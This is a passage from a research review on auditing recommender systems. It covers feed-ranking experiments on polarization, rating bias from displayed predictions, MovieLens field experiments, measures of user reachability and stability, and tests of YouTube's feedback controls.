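Although the experiment lasted six months, nobody had used a new ranker for more than about four and a half months when they answered the follow-up surveys. The first rankers started on 6 September, and the last survey ended on 20 January. The three rankers that added posts did not start on Facebook until 21 October, about a week before the pre-election survey began.

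### The problem of testing ten outcomes

Stray and colleagues recorded in advance that they would test ten primary outcomes. At the 5 per cent significance level, a test has a 5 per cent chance of giving a significant result even when there is no effect. If there were no effect on any of the ten outcomes and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The true figure is probably a little lower, because the same people answered all the questions and so the outcomes aren't fully independent.

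Neither the paper nor its supplement describes a correction for the number of tests, and the tables mark significance without one. A strict correction would divide 0.05 by ten, giving a threshold of 0.005. The published estimate for polarization implies a P value of about 0.024, so it would not meet that threshold. The study's best-supported survey result is that the rankers slightly worsened people's experiences on social media, which would meet the threshold with a P value of about 0.002.

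Dividing the threshold by ten may be too strict for polarization. Four of the five rankers aimed to reduce it, and someone who considers it the study's main question could reasonably accept the usual threshold. Announcing the outcomes in advance also prevented the researchers from searching through dozens of measures for one that showed an effect. But the plan did not specify exactly how to combine the four polarization questions into an index, which left them some choice.

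All five rankers moved polarization in the same direction, but these results aren't independent, because the researchers compared every ranker with the same control group. If the control group became a little more polarized by chance, all five rankers would appear to reduce polarization. The earlier result from X is better support than the agreement among the five rankers, because it came from different people.

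The effect might also depend on X. Among people who hadn't used X before the experiment, polarization fell by 0.015 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The interval, roughly −0.05 to 0.02, still includes the overall estimate, so the rankers may have worked on Facebook and Reddit too. This sample provides little evidence for either possibility.

### Slanted recommendations on an imitation of YouTube

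Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website that resembled YouTube and recruited 8,883 people for four experiments, one about gun control and three about the minimum wage. The site used real videos and real YouTube recommendations, but the researchers controlled the mix of recommended videos.

In the first three experiments, participants answered a survey about the policy and returned a week later to watch an opening video. They then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. For one group, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. The other group got two from each side. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, while moderates started with one from a randomly assigned side.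 Participants watched for 23 minutes on average and answered the survey again straight afterwards.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their views. Most differences in policy attitudes were not statistically significant. The two exceptions were both in the third experiment, on the minimum wage. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative, and made moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. These two results are less likely to be due to chance because the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. They found no consistent effect on affective polarization or trust in the media.

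The null results are fairly precise. For conservatives in the gun-control experiment, the largest effect within the confidence interval was 0.04, equivalent to 16 per cent of them moving one step on every five-point question.

Liu and colleagues argue that 23 minutes is long enough to find an effect, since experiments often change political attitudes with messages that last a minute or two. But those experiments typically compare people who saw a message with people who did not. In this study, both groups watched videos about the same policy, and the slanted recommendations changed the mix only slightly. They made liberals 6 percentage points more likely to choose a liberal video, and conservatives 12 points less likely. Each person chose four videos, so the difference was about a quarter of a video for liberals and half a video for conservatives. It is not surprising that such a small difference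 had little effect.

The opening video had a clearer influence. Moderates who started with a conservative video and then got slanted recommendations ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. With balanced recommendations, this difference was not detectable.

The fourth experiment tested "rabbit holes", in which videos become increasingly extreme. Participants could not choose what to watch, and saw a fixed sequence of minimum-wage videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. Increasing the extremity made no detectable difference, although moderates moved modestly towards whichever side they watched. The side the videos take may therefore matter more than whether they become more extreme, at least within one session.

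These experiments can't show what years of viewing would do, or detect an effect confined to a small group of vulnerable people. The recommendations also didn't draw on anyone's viewing history. For ethical reasons, the researchers avoided subjects such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism, which feature in many fears about YouTube.

### More news on the real YouTube

An extension can also change recommendations by influencing what the platform learns about a user. In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) did this by playing news videos in a background tab every ten minutes while participants had their browser open. Of every four videos played, one came from a left-leaning outlet, two from centrist outlets and one from a right-leaning outlet. YouTube added these videos to each participant's viewing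 history and adjusted its recommendations.

The researchers recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users and analysed the 1,188 who watched enough videos. After a week of normal use, 430 of them had the extension play news in the background for two weeks. Another 422 saw a banner about the benefits of news, and the remaining 336 were in a control group.

In the first group, news rose from 7.9 to 16.4 per cent of recommendations and from 4.5 to 18.7 per cent of the videos people watched. They watched about one more news video per active day than the control group. A week after the background videos stopped, they were still watching a quarter of a video more a day. The banner had no significant effect. People who watch little news may therefore do so partly because YouTube rarely recommends it to them.

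Yu and colleagues found no link between watching more news and political participation, accuracy of beliefs, affective polarization or support for democratic norms. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because their main analysis related these outcomes to the amount of news each person watched, holding the assigned group constant, instead of simply comparing the randomly assigned groups. Holding the group constant removes the differences that random assignment created and leaves a comparison between people in the same group who watched more or less news, partly by choice.

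Suppose the extra news made everyone in the first group slightly less hostile to the other party, but the people who watched the most news in every group were strong partisans who became more hostile during those weeks. The analysis could find no link between news viewing and hostility, or could even link more viewing to more hostility, although the change in recommendations had reduced hostility. The intention-to-treat effect would avoid this problem.

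The sample is also too small to detect the effects that the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reported. Even if everyone in the two groups had answered the survey, a simple comparison of 430 people with 336 would have a margin of error of about 0.14 standard deviations. Adjusting for earlier answers would narrow this, but probably not enough to detect an effect as small as the 0.044 reported for Add News. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other.

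### Why the results differ

The four studies changed different content, by different amounts and for different lengths of time.

| Study | Content changed | Dose | Treatment before the attitude survey | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile political posts | 91% less or 23% more, during about 44 minutes a day on X | 7 days | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |
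| Stray and colleagues | Bridging, hostile, surprising or news posts | Five rankers, during about 9 minutes a day on three platforms | About a week to four and a half months | 0.03 standard deviations less polarization |
| Liu and colleagues | Political balance of recommended videos | Three of four from one side instead of two, for 23 minutes | One session | Mostly none detected |
| Yu and colleagues | Amount of balanced news | About one more news video per active day | 2 weeks | None detected |

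The number of minutes people spent on the feeds each day may explain part of the pattern, but the length of the experiments doesn't, since the largest effect came after only a week. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge used the three platforms on a computer for about 9 minutes a day in total, and many presumably saw the usual ranking on their phones. In the earlier experiment on X, people had the feed open for an average of 44 minutes a day, though half spent less than about 19.

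The effect probably also depends on how closely the content relates to the attitude being measured. Posts that insult the other party are directly relevant to how people feel about it, and removing them changed those feelings. A video about the minimum wage might change someone's opinion of the policy without changing how much she likes Republicans. A similar mismatch may help explain the null result of the later Meta experiment, which cut content from untrustworthy sources by about 70 per cent, according to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026). Such content can be false without being hostile, and many people already see little of it.

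An auditor should therefore be cautious about concluding from one of these studies that recommender systems do or do not polarise people. The best-supported claim is only that seeing fewer hostile political posts on X can make people feel slightly warmer towards the other party for at least a short time.

### Effects on what people post

All four studies changed what some people saw while leaving the rest of the platform as it was. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary in the *HKS Misinformation Review*, argues that studies of individual beliefs miss how ranking affects what people post. Ranking gives some messages more reach, and people who post learn what spreads. Over time, this changes the posts available to everyone, including people who use a chronological feed.

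An experiment that changes the feeds of a small share of readers can't detect how changing everyone's feed would affect what people post. Suppose researchers remove hostile posts from the feeds of 1,000 people on a platform with 10 million users. A politician whose hostile posts usually reach 100,000 people would lose about ten readers. She wouldn't notice, so she would go on posting as before. If the platform demoted hostile posts for everyone, hers would lose most of their audience, and she would have a strong reason to write something else.

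This is a good reason not to treat a small effect on readers as the total effect of an algorithm. Stray and colleagues similarly expect larger benefits if a whole platform adopted their rankers, and they cite research in which creators changed their behaviour in response to algorithms. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they held the supply of videos largely fixed.

But the argument doesn't establish how large the effect on supply is, or that it would always be in the same direction. People would adapt to a new ranking too, and might learn to rank well without becoming more constructive. For example, Stray and colleagues had planned to reward posts for nuance, but dropped the measure after finding that it mostly detected comment length. On a platform that used it, people could have gained readers just by writing longer comments. Hostile authors might also move to another platform and take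 their followers with them.

It is also unclear whether engagement ranking rewards hostility in particular. In the experiment on X, hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. If that holds more widely, authors would learn from the ranking to post about politics, but not necessarily to be hostile.

To measure the effect on supply, researchers would have to randomise authors or whole communities. A platform could choose half of its large political accounts at random, demote their hostile posts, tell all the accounts how many people each post reached, and see whether the two groups' posts diverged over several months. This would still miss changes that spread to both groups because authors copy each other. Randomising whole countries or language communities would reduce that problem, but there are few of them and they differ in many ways.

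Outsiders could learn something from changes that platforms make anyway. When a company announces that it has reduced the weight its ranking gives to replies or reshares, researchers could compare what the same accounts posted before and after the change, using their posts on another platform as a control. Auditors would have to start collecting posts before the change, because some authors will later delete posts that no longer suit them.

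## Testing whether recommendations change tastes and purchases

Researchers can test whether a feed changed someone's politics by asking the same survey questions before and after. Tastes in films, music or books are harder to measure, because people mostly reveal them by choosing, and a recommender influences choices in several ways at once. If a woman watches twice as many crime films as she did a year ago, she may like them more than she used to. She may also like them as much as before but have learned of several that suit her, or they may have been on her screen when she sat down to watch something.

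### Separating taste from information and exposure

Researchers can separate the effect of a recommendation's information from the effect of exposure by randomising films. They take films that the system expects a user to like about equally and divide them at random into three groups. The system recommends the first group, the researchers show her the second without recommending it, and they leave the third alone as a control. If she watches more of the second group than the third, exposure by itself affects what she watches. If she watches still more of the first group, the recommendation had an effect beyond exposure. Surveys about films she hasn't watched can then test whether the recommendation changed what she expected of them.

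This design can't detect a change in taste, because the same person chooses from all three groups. If she comes to like crime films in general, she will watch more of them from every group. To test for a change in taste, researchers have to randomly assign some users to be recommended many crime films and others few. After some months, they end these recommendations, offer everyone the same unfamiliar crime films with the same descriptions, and compare what the two sets of users choose.

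Even then, the users who got more crime films may just know the genre better. Researchers can check by asking all users to re-rate crime films they saw before the experiment. People have little left to learn about those films, so higher ratings from the users who got more crime films would suggest that their taste had changed.

| What the recommendations changed | Films shown but not recommended | Recommended films | New ratings of old favourites |
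|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure only | More viewing | The same increase | No change |
| Information | No change | More viewing | No change |
| Taste for the whole genre | More viewing, as in the untouched group | More viewing, as in the untouched group | Higher |

### Predicted ratings that pull users' own ratings

The re-rating check works only if the site hides its predictions, because people adjust their ratings towards predictions they have seen. Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, tested this on MovieLens, a film-recommendation site run by University of Minnesota researchers. They asked users to re-rate films and showed some of them a "prediction" one point above or below their original rating. These users' new ratings tended to move in the same direction as the prediction. Sami (2009), in the lecture slides *Explanations and Interface Variations*, puts the consistency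 of re-ratings at about 60 per cent.

Those users may have relied on the prediction because they had half forgotten the film. To rule this out, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, had people watch a television programme in a laboratory and rate it immediately. Their ratings still moved towards the one displayed, in proportion to how much the researchers had altered it. The effect also depended on how reliable participants believed the system to be, so they weren't just repeating the number they saw.

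The group's later review, *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, reports that raising or lowering the displayed prediction by one star, on a scale of one to five, moved people's own ratings in the same direction by about 0.35 stars on average. The effect appeared with films, television programmes, songs and jokes.

Predicted ratings also affected what people would pay. In one set of experiments, participants saw a predicted rating for a digital song and then named their own price for it, from 0 to 99 cents. An extra star in the predicted rating raised the price they offered by almost 20 per cent. This happened even when participants had to listen to a sample first.

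The prediction didn't necessarily change people's tastes, since they may have enjoyed the song no more than they would have otherwise. A listener who isn't sure how good a song is could reasonably treat the system's rating as a second opinion. The payments show that the effect isn't limited to careless answers on a rating form, but not that the listener would play the song more often a month later.

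The bias also seems to require a visible rating, since lists of top recommendations without ratings had no detectable effect on how people rated the items. So the finding applies more directly to a shop or film site that displays stars than to a video feed. Adomavicius and colleagues tested seven display designs. None removed the bias, though graphical displays reduced it when users gave their own ratings as numbers.

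### What biased ratings do to the training data

Recommender systems that train on ratings usually treat them as independent evidence of what users like. Suppose a user would give a film 3 stars if she saw no prediction, but the site shows her a prediction of 4. If her rating moves 0.35 stars toward the prediction for each star of difference, she gives the film 3.35. The system then records an error of 0.65 stars instead of a full star, so it looks more accurate than it is.

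The system also trains on her rating of 3.35. If it then predicts 3.35 for a similar film that she would otherwise have rated 3, she rates that film about 3.12. The error fades over a few rounds in this example, but it could last longer in a real system, which combines each new rating with many old ones that may have the same bias. A seller could exploit this by using fake reviews to raise a product's predicted rating, since genuine customers who saw the inflated prediction would then rate the product higher too. Sami describes such manipulation as somewhat self-sustaining.

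Like clicks, ratings are scarce for items that the system rarely recommends. Engineers can partly correct for this by giving more weight to ratings that were unlikely to exist. If a user had a one in ten chance of rating a film, her rating counts ten times. This compensates for missing ratings, but it doesn't correct ratings that were influenced by a prediction the user saw. A rating of 3.35 stays 3.35, perhaps with ten times the weight. An auditor should therefore ask whether users saw a prediction before they gave the ratings used to train the system.

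### The MovieLens field experiment

Researchers have separated the effects of information and exposure most directly on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that doesn't stream films and so has no financial reason to favour one over another. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2022) used the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings for each user. The researchers went down each user's list three films at a time, randomly assigning one to a control group, one to an exposure-only group and one to a recommendation group. This gave each user three groups of 250 films with nearly identical predicted ratings.

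Each day a user visited, the site asked her about ten films from the exposure-only and recommendation groups, showing only the title and poster of each. If she hadn't watched a film, she estimated how she would rate it and said how certain she was. The survey made her consider each film without presenting it as a recommendation. Then she went to the home page, where all eight "top picks" came from the recommendation group, each with a predicted rating and a link to more details.

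The experiment lasted about six months, and the analysis covers 1,006 users. Because the site can't observe what people watch, the researchers used two measures of viewing. The looser one counted a film as watched if the user rated it. The stricter one, which they prefer, also required the user to have previously marked the film as unwatched or to give a recent viewing date. The table covers films the site surveyed or recommended and the films it had matched to them.

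| Group | Watched, stricter measure | Watched, looser measure |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Exposure only | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Recommendation | 3.2% | 3.6% |

Exposure accounts for only 0.2 of the 2 percentage points by which recommended films exceeded the control group on the stricter measure, but for 1.1 of 2.4 points, nearly half, on the looser one. That share is probably larger because the survey also asked people to rate films they had already seen, so some old viewings counted as new. On both measures, recommending a film increased viewing more than showing its poster in a survey did.

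Aridor and colleagues attribute the additional effect to information. Users were more likely to watch films that they expected to like and felt certain about. Recommending a film also made users more likely to look it up, raising the rate at which they opened its details page by 4.5 percentage points, from 1.2 per cent for comparable films that the site had not recommended.

The evidence that recommendations changed beliefs is weaker. On average, recommending a film did not make users more certain about it or bring their expected rating closer to the site's prediction. Recommendations had an effect only when users had been very uncertain about a film. For the films they were least sure about, the estimates imply that a recommendation reduced uncertainty by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 and moved the expected rating about 0.06 stars closer to the prediction.

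These changes are too small to explain the extra viewing. Moving from the highest to the lowest uncertainty was associated with a 2 to 3 percentage point increase in viewing, and an extra star of expected quality with an increase of about 1 point. Changes of 0.02 and 0.06 would add roughly a tenth of a point, compared with the 1.8 points that recommendation added. The researchers can partly explain this gap. They could re-survey people only about films they still hadn't watched, so the comparison left out anyone a recommendation had already persuaded to watch.

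The two kinds of exposure may also have been unequal. Recommended films appeared on the home page, where users were probably looking for something to watch and could click for details, while each survey film appeared as one of ten questions, with nothing to click on. Some of the effect attributed to the information in a recommendation could therefore come from more convenient exposure. Showing exposure-only films on the home page too, in a row labelled as random, would help to separate the two effects.

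A newer version of the study, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), again concludes that information matters more than exposure, and adds that the effect of information is particularly strong for less experienced users. This makes sense because they have more to learn, although even they had rated more than 100 films before being invited to the experiment.

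Users in the experiment were also more certain about films that resembled ones they had already watched. Suppose a recommendation leads the woman in the earlier example to watch one crime film, which she enjoys. She now has a better idea of what other crime films are like and may choose several more. Someone could easily mistake this for a change in taste, even though she would have enjoyed those films just as much a year ago. The link between watching similar films and being more certain is only a correlation, and the researchers found no similar effect from recommendations that users hadn't followed.

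### Helping shoppers find what they already want

If recommendations mostly supply information, they may change purchases by helping people satisfy their existing tastes. In *Beyond the Stars*, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2025) used a large online experiment to test when this happens. Where everyone agreed on which product was better, average ratings steered people towards it and left them better off. Where people's preferences differed, average ratings did not help them find a product that suited them, but algorithmic recommendations and ratings filtered for the individual did.

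For example, if half of customers give a dark roast coffee five stars and a light roast one star, and the other half do the reverse, both coffees average three stars. A new customer can't use those averages to choose between the coffees, but she could use ratings from people who share her taste.

This is good evidence that recommendations can improve choices without changing anyone's taste. But the experiment tested how well products matched people's preferences, not whether those preferences later changed. Recommenders can affect sales by giving people information, but *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search?*, which describes a randomised experiment with online shoppers, points out that they may also just make a website easier to navigate. So an auditor who finds that recommendations increased sales of running shoes can't conclude that they made people keener on running.

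### The barrier to exit on Amazon

Auditors who can't run an experiment may try to detect influence in old records. In *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, Rakova and Chowdhury (2019) proposed a measure called the barrier to exit, which estimates how much effort a user must make before a system recognises that her preferences have changed. In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) applied it to Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018.

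The calculation begins with a score for each user's interest in a category in each period:

interest = m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + … + mₙrₙ

where r is the rating she gave a book and m is how well the book fits the category, from 0 to 1. If she gives five stars to a book that fits "thriller" at 0.8 and two stars to one that fits at 0.5, her interest in thrillers is 4 + 1 = 5. Her recent scores also define a normal range, which runs from two standard deviations below their average to two above.

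A user leaves a category when her score for it falls from above this range to below it. The barrier to exit is the sum of her scores inside the range along the way. Scores of 3, 2 and 2 give a barrier of 7, and a single score of 3 gives a barrier of 3. If she drops straight from above the range to below it, the barrier is undefined and she doesn't appear in the results.

Because the barrier is a sum, people who rate more books tend to have higher barriers, so Rystrøm adjusted for activity. He also allowed for differences between users and between some 330 categories. The barrier grew by about 1.8 per cent a year, which compounds to roughly 43 per cent over 20 years. One would expect this growth if Amazon had made it harder for people to change their preferences, but Rystrøm does not consider it a "smoking gun".

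One problem is that Amazon's recommendations probably depend much more on what people browse and buy than on what they rate. Someone could buy ten thrillers, lose interest and move on to cookbooks without rating anything, and the change would appear in Amazon's records but not in the public data. Another problem is that Rakova and Chowdhury designed the measure for MovieLens, where users rate films to get better recommendations, whereas Amazon customers write reviews mainly for other shoppers. Even the active Amazon users in this study had rated an average of only 43 books, compared with about 740 films for the average MovieLens user.

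The sample is also very selective. Of about 15 million users in the data, some 350,000 had more than 20 ratings, and only about 51,000 had left a category in the way the measure requires. The sample leaves out people who wanted to leave but never managed to, whom a high barrier should affect most. It also has few observations from Amazon's early years, which makes the long-term trend less certain.

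Better data alone would not show whether recommendations made the barrier grow. A reader who tires of thrillers gradually will have more scores inside her normal range than one who gives them up overnight, with or without a recommender. The barrier could also have grown because Amazon attracted different customers or sold more kinds of books. To attribute the growth to recommendations, an auditor would need to compare these readers with similar ones whose recommendations had not changed over the same years.

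### Whether changes in taste last

Few studies have tested whether recommendations cause lasting changes in taste. Adomavicius and colleagues note in their review that most experiments on predicted ratings measured only immediate effects, and that little research had checked whether the bias lasted even a day or a month. The MovieLens experiment ran for much longer, but it measured which films people watched and what they expected of unseen ones, not whether they came to enjoy a genre more. The formal models of preference shift assume that one recommendation can alter how a person responds to later ones, but these experiments provide little evidence on how often that happens.

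Studies of variety are also inconclusive. Rystrøm describes earlier research on MovieLens in which the range of films users encountered narrowed slightly over time, though it narrowed less for those who followed the recommendations. A filter bubble would have made it narrow more for them. But users chose whether to follow the recommendations, and people with broad tastes may have been more willing to do so.

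The YouTube experiment that played news videos in the background comes closer to testing whether effects last, because people were still watching slightly more news a week after the videos stopped. They may have acquired a taste for news, or YouTube may have kept recommending it, since the background videos were still in their viewing histories. Deleting those videos from half the participants' histories would have helped show which explanation was right.

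A proper test of whether recommendations change tastes would need many people, because the effects may be small. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each. If half of them dropped out over a year, each group would have to start with more than 3,100.

Randomising genres within each user would probably require fewer people. A music service could pick two genres that a listener rarely plays, such as jazz and folk, and randomly choose one to recommend for six months. It would then stop favouring that genre, remove the resulting plays from the data used to generate her recommendations, and wait another six months. She would then rate unfamiliar songs from both genres without seeing their titles or any predicted ratings. If listeners consistently preferred the recommended genre, the recommendations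 would have had a lasting effect on what they enjoy. The two genres would have to be fairly different, since someone who learns to like jazz may also start to like blues.

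## Measuring how much control users have over their recommendations

A user whose feed covers only one subject may want nothing else, or may be unable to get anything else. Akpinar and colleagues, who gave the example of the dog lover on Instagram, argue that an auditor can't tell which from the feed alone. The auditor has to ask what the system would show the user if her own data or other users' data were different. If the dog lover started watching cooking videos and still got only dogs a month later, the system would be limiting her.

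Their method has three steps. First, the auditor chooses which changes to the data to permit, such as changing up to five of a user's ratings. Next, the auditor chooses an outcome, usually the next item the system recommends. Finally, the auditor defines a measure that combines the outcomes under all the permitted changes into one number. The choice of permitted changes matters a great deal in a test of user control. If they include changes to a user's age, the system may look responsive even though she can't change her age.

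### Reachability

Reachability is the highest probability of being recommended an item that a user can bring about by changing at most B entries in her own data:

reachability = max P(Yʷ = k), over all w in W

Here k is the item, and W is the set of permitted versions of the user's record, those that differ from her real record in at most B entries. Each w is one of these versions, and Yʷ is what the system would recommend next if w replaced her real record. Many systems choose partly at random, so P is the probability that this recommendation is k, and max is the highest value of P that any permitted version gives.

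Suppose a nurse is retraining as a programmer and uses a job site that currently lists one nursing vacancy and one programming vacancy. She has saved six nursing jobs and no programming jobs. The site scores each vacancy by the number of jobs she has saved in its field, and recommends the programming vacancy with probability 1/(1 + eᵍ), where g is the nursing score minus the programming score. Each change to her history removes a saved nursing job or adds a saved programming job, which reduces g by 1.

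| Changes allowed (B) | Lowest possible g | Reachability of the programming vacancy | Multiple of the original probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.25% | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.7% | 19 |
| 6 | 0 | 50% | 202 |
| 8 | −2 | 88% | 356 |

With eight changes she has a great deal of control. But if the site also gave nursing vacancies six points because of an old job title that she couldn't edit, six changes would get her to only 0.25 per cent. Whether that is a fault depends partly on her qualifications. Akpinar and colleagues consider low reachability a sign of too little control if, for instance, the user has everything the job requires. A nurse halfway through a programming course may not meet all the requirements.

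In *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021) call the measure in the last column of the table "lift". An auditor needs both reachability and lift. A site that tossed a coin between the two vacancies would have a reachability of 50 per cent, but a lift of only 1 because nothing the nurse did would make any difference. With three changes, she would still rarely see the programming vacancy, despite the high lift of 19.

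### Items that nobody can reach

Reachability comes from research on what people could change to reverse a decision such as a loan rejection. In *Recommendations and User Agency*, Dean, Rich and Recht (2019) extended this to recommenders, which choose among thousands of items instead of between yes and no. They studied matrix factorisation, a common method that represents each user and each item as a list of numbers and multiplies the two lists to predict a rating.

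This method can make an item unreachable by accident. Suppose a site describes each film by two numbers, one for how much comedy it has and one for how much horror. A pure comedy is (1, 0), a pure horror film is (0, 1) and a mild comedy-horror is (0.4, 0.4). For a user who likes both genres equally, with preferences (0.5, 0.5), the first two films score 0.5 each and the third scores 0.4. As long as preferences can't be negative, no user will ever see the comedy-horror at the top of her list, however she rates other films.

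Dean and colleagues looked for such films in models trained on about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films. For users who had rated fewer than 100 films, the model with 16 numbers per film could recommend about 60 per cent of the films, while the models with 256 or 512 numbers could recommend about 99 per cent. These are lower bounds, because the test can miss reachable films. The films that failed the test tended to have fewer and lower ratings, and the feedback loop could keep their ratings few and low.

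A larger model makes more films available to users, but they have to change more ratings to steer it. When users could respond to only five new films, they could reach more of the catalogue with the smaller models.

Curmei and colleagues then extended the measure to systems that choose partly at random, and used it to test whether users could overcome popularity bias. With a method that recommends films similar to those a user has rated, the rank correlation between a film's average rating and its chance of being recommended was 0.95. Users could do almost nothing about this bias, since the correlation was still 0.94 when every user did whatever would most help each film get recommended. With matrix factorisation, the same behaviour lowered the correlation from 0.87 to 0.57, so users could undo some of the bias.

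They also proved that reachability can increase without making predictions less accurate. In the film example, a designer could add a third number to each film, giving (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.82), and set every user's third number to zero. This doesn't change any predicted ratings, but if a user's new ratings raise her third number, the comedy-horror can now come first. The proof assumes that users can give any number as a rating, so it doesn't guarantee the same result on a site that uses a five-star scale.

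### Stability

The nurse also has little control if strangers can easily change what she sees. Akpinar and colleagues measure this by the largest change that up to B other users could cause:

largest change = max d(Y, Yʷ), over all w in W

W now contains all versions of the training data in which the nurse's record stays the same but at most B other users' records change, appear or disappear. Again, w is any one of these versions. Y is what the system recommends to her now, Yʷ is what it would recommend after training on w, and d is the auditor's measure of how different the two are. A high result means low stability.

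Suppose the nurse has made her eight changes, so the site recommends the programming vacancy with a probability of 88 per cent. An agency that is short of nurses organises 300 accounts to click on the nursing vacancy, and every 100 clicks add a point to its score. This raises g from −2 to 1, and the probability of recommending the programming vacancy falls to 27 per cent. If d is the change in probability, the result is 0.61. If the accounts had clicked on the programming vacancy instead, the probability would have risen to 99 per cent, a change of only 0.11. The largest change for B = 300 is therefore 0.61, and the agency has undone most of the nurse's work without changing her data.

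The choice of d can decide the result. If the flood of clicks replaced one hospital's vacancy with another's, the auditor might reasonably count that as no change. Perfect stability isn't desirable, because recommenders depend on other people's data. If hundreds of former nurses really liked a certain programming course, the site should be able to learn from them. An auditor should set B at a number of accounts that someone could plausibly organise, and check separately whether the influence is genuine.

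### Several rounds of recommendations

Both measures cover a single recommendation, but users and systems respond to each other over time. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) therefore define versions that cover several rounds in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*. The past version measures how a user's recommendations today would differ if she had given different ratings to the items she saw. The future version measures how she could change her future recommendations when she can rate only the items the system shows her.

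Users' control can differ greatly depending on whether they can edit their history or have to wait for suitable recommendations. The nurse needs only eight changes if she can edit her history. If she has to wait for the site to recommend programming vacancies, they will make up about one in every 400 recommendations, so she will have few chances to save any.

Sharma and colleagues tested their measures on about a million film ratings. Allowing changes over five rounds instead of one increased users' reachability but made their recommendations less stable, because other users had more chances to influence those recommendations. Matrix factorisation gave users more reachability and less stability than a recurrent network, which processes each user's history in order. A system that responds readily to its users may therefore be easier for a coordinated group to manipulate, although two models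 are too few to show that this is always true.

### Finding the component responsible

If no reasonable change brings up an item, the auditor will want to know which part of the system is keeping it out. *FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the obvious method, switching off one component at a time, can fail badly.

In one example from Li and colleagues, nine methods each proposed up to 200 films for a user. The system merged the proposals into a list of 200, ranked them and displayed the top ten. *Mary Poppins* came 15th. Switching off one method that hadn't proposed the film made no difference, and neither did switching off three others together. But when the researchers switched off all four, the film rose to sixth place. The first method had been supporting competing films, and the other three had masked its effect.

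Li and colleagues count a component as responsible if switching it off changes the outcome, even if it does so only after other components have been switched off without changing the outcome. Across 258,809 cases, testing components one at a time found at most 7.45 per cent of the responsible ones. This definition is generous, and a company might see little reason to blame a component that matters only when three others are off. Most cases had no responsible component. The method tries every combination of components. Nine components that can each be on or off have 512 combinations, but 30 would have more than a billion. Li and colleagues used a system they had rebuilt for research, and they don't claim that the method would work at the scale of a real platform.

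### Access and realism

Outsiders can estimate reachability roughly by changing what an automated account does. They generally can't measure stability, because that requires changing other users' data and retraining the system. Even researchers with full access take shortcuts. When a user's ratings changed, for example, Sharma and colleagues updated the numbers representing the user but not those representing the films, because retraining everything after each change would have taken too long.

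An auditor who can only submit data and see the output can search by making small changes and building on those that help. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, this search matched full access for stability but found smaller gains in reachability. So an item may be reachable even if an outside auditor fails to find a way to reach it.

Reachability also assumes that users make the best possible changes. Curmei and colleagues chose this best case because it depends only on the system's design, whereas predicting what users will probably do requires a model of human behaviour. Low reachability is therefore strong evidence against a system, since even a perfectly informed user couldn't get the item recommended. High reachability is much weaker evidence in its favour, because real users may not make the best changes.

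Akpinar and colleagues suggest averaging over random changes instead. If the nurse made three changes, each as likely to favour nursing as programming, the average probability of seeing the programming vacancy would be 0.9 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent in the best case. Real users do better than chance but worse than an optimiser. An auditor could measure how much better than chance they do by asking people to seek a certain kind of item and recording how many succeed.

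### Testing YouTube's buttons

Most people use the controls they can see, such as a "Not interested" button, rather than editing their histories one entry at a time. Auditors can test these controls without access to the system's code. The largest such test is Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?*, a 2022 study of YouTube with 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Mozilla randomly assigned each person's button to send YouTube a dislike, a "Not interested", another kind of feedback, or, for a control group, nothing.

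Mozilla used a language-based measure of similarity to count how many later recommendations resembled the rejected videos, then compared the groups. According to Engadget, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of unwanted recommendations and "Not interested" only 11 per cent. Both figures are relative reductions. Tubefilter (2022) gives the rate of bad recommendations as 39 per cent in the control group and 22 per cent with "Don't recommend channel", which is 17 percentage points lower. Tubefilter describes these rates as percentages of participants, but Mozilla's *Quantitative study* calculates them from pairs of videos, so they don't show how many people received bad recommendations.

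Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about "Not interested". Their automated accounts watched 40 videos on one subject, such as atheism or right-wing politics, and then repeated a single action up to 40 times to remove that subject from their recommendations. The table compares the reductions in unwanted recommendations, with the automated accounts' results measured on the homepage.

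| Control | Mozilla's volunteers | Automated accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30% for recommended videos, 45% for videos already watched |

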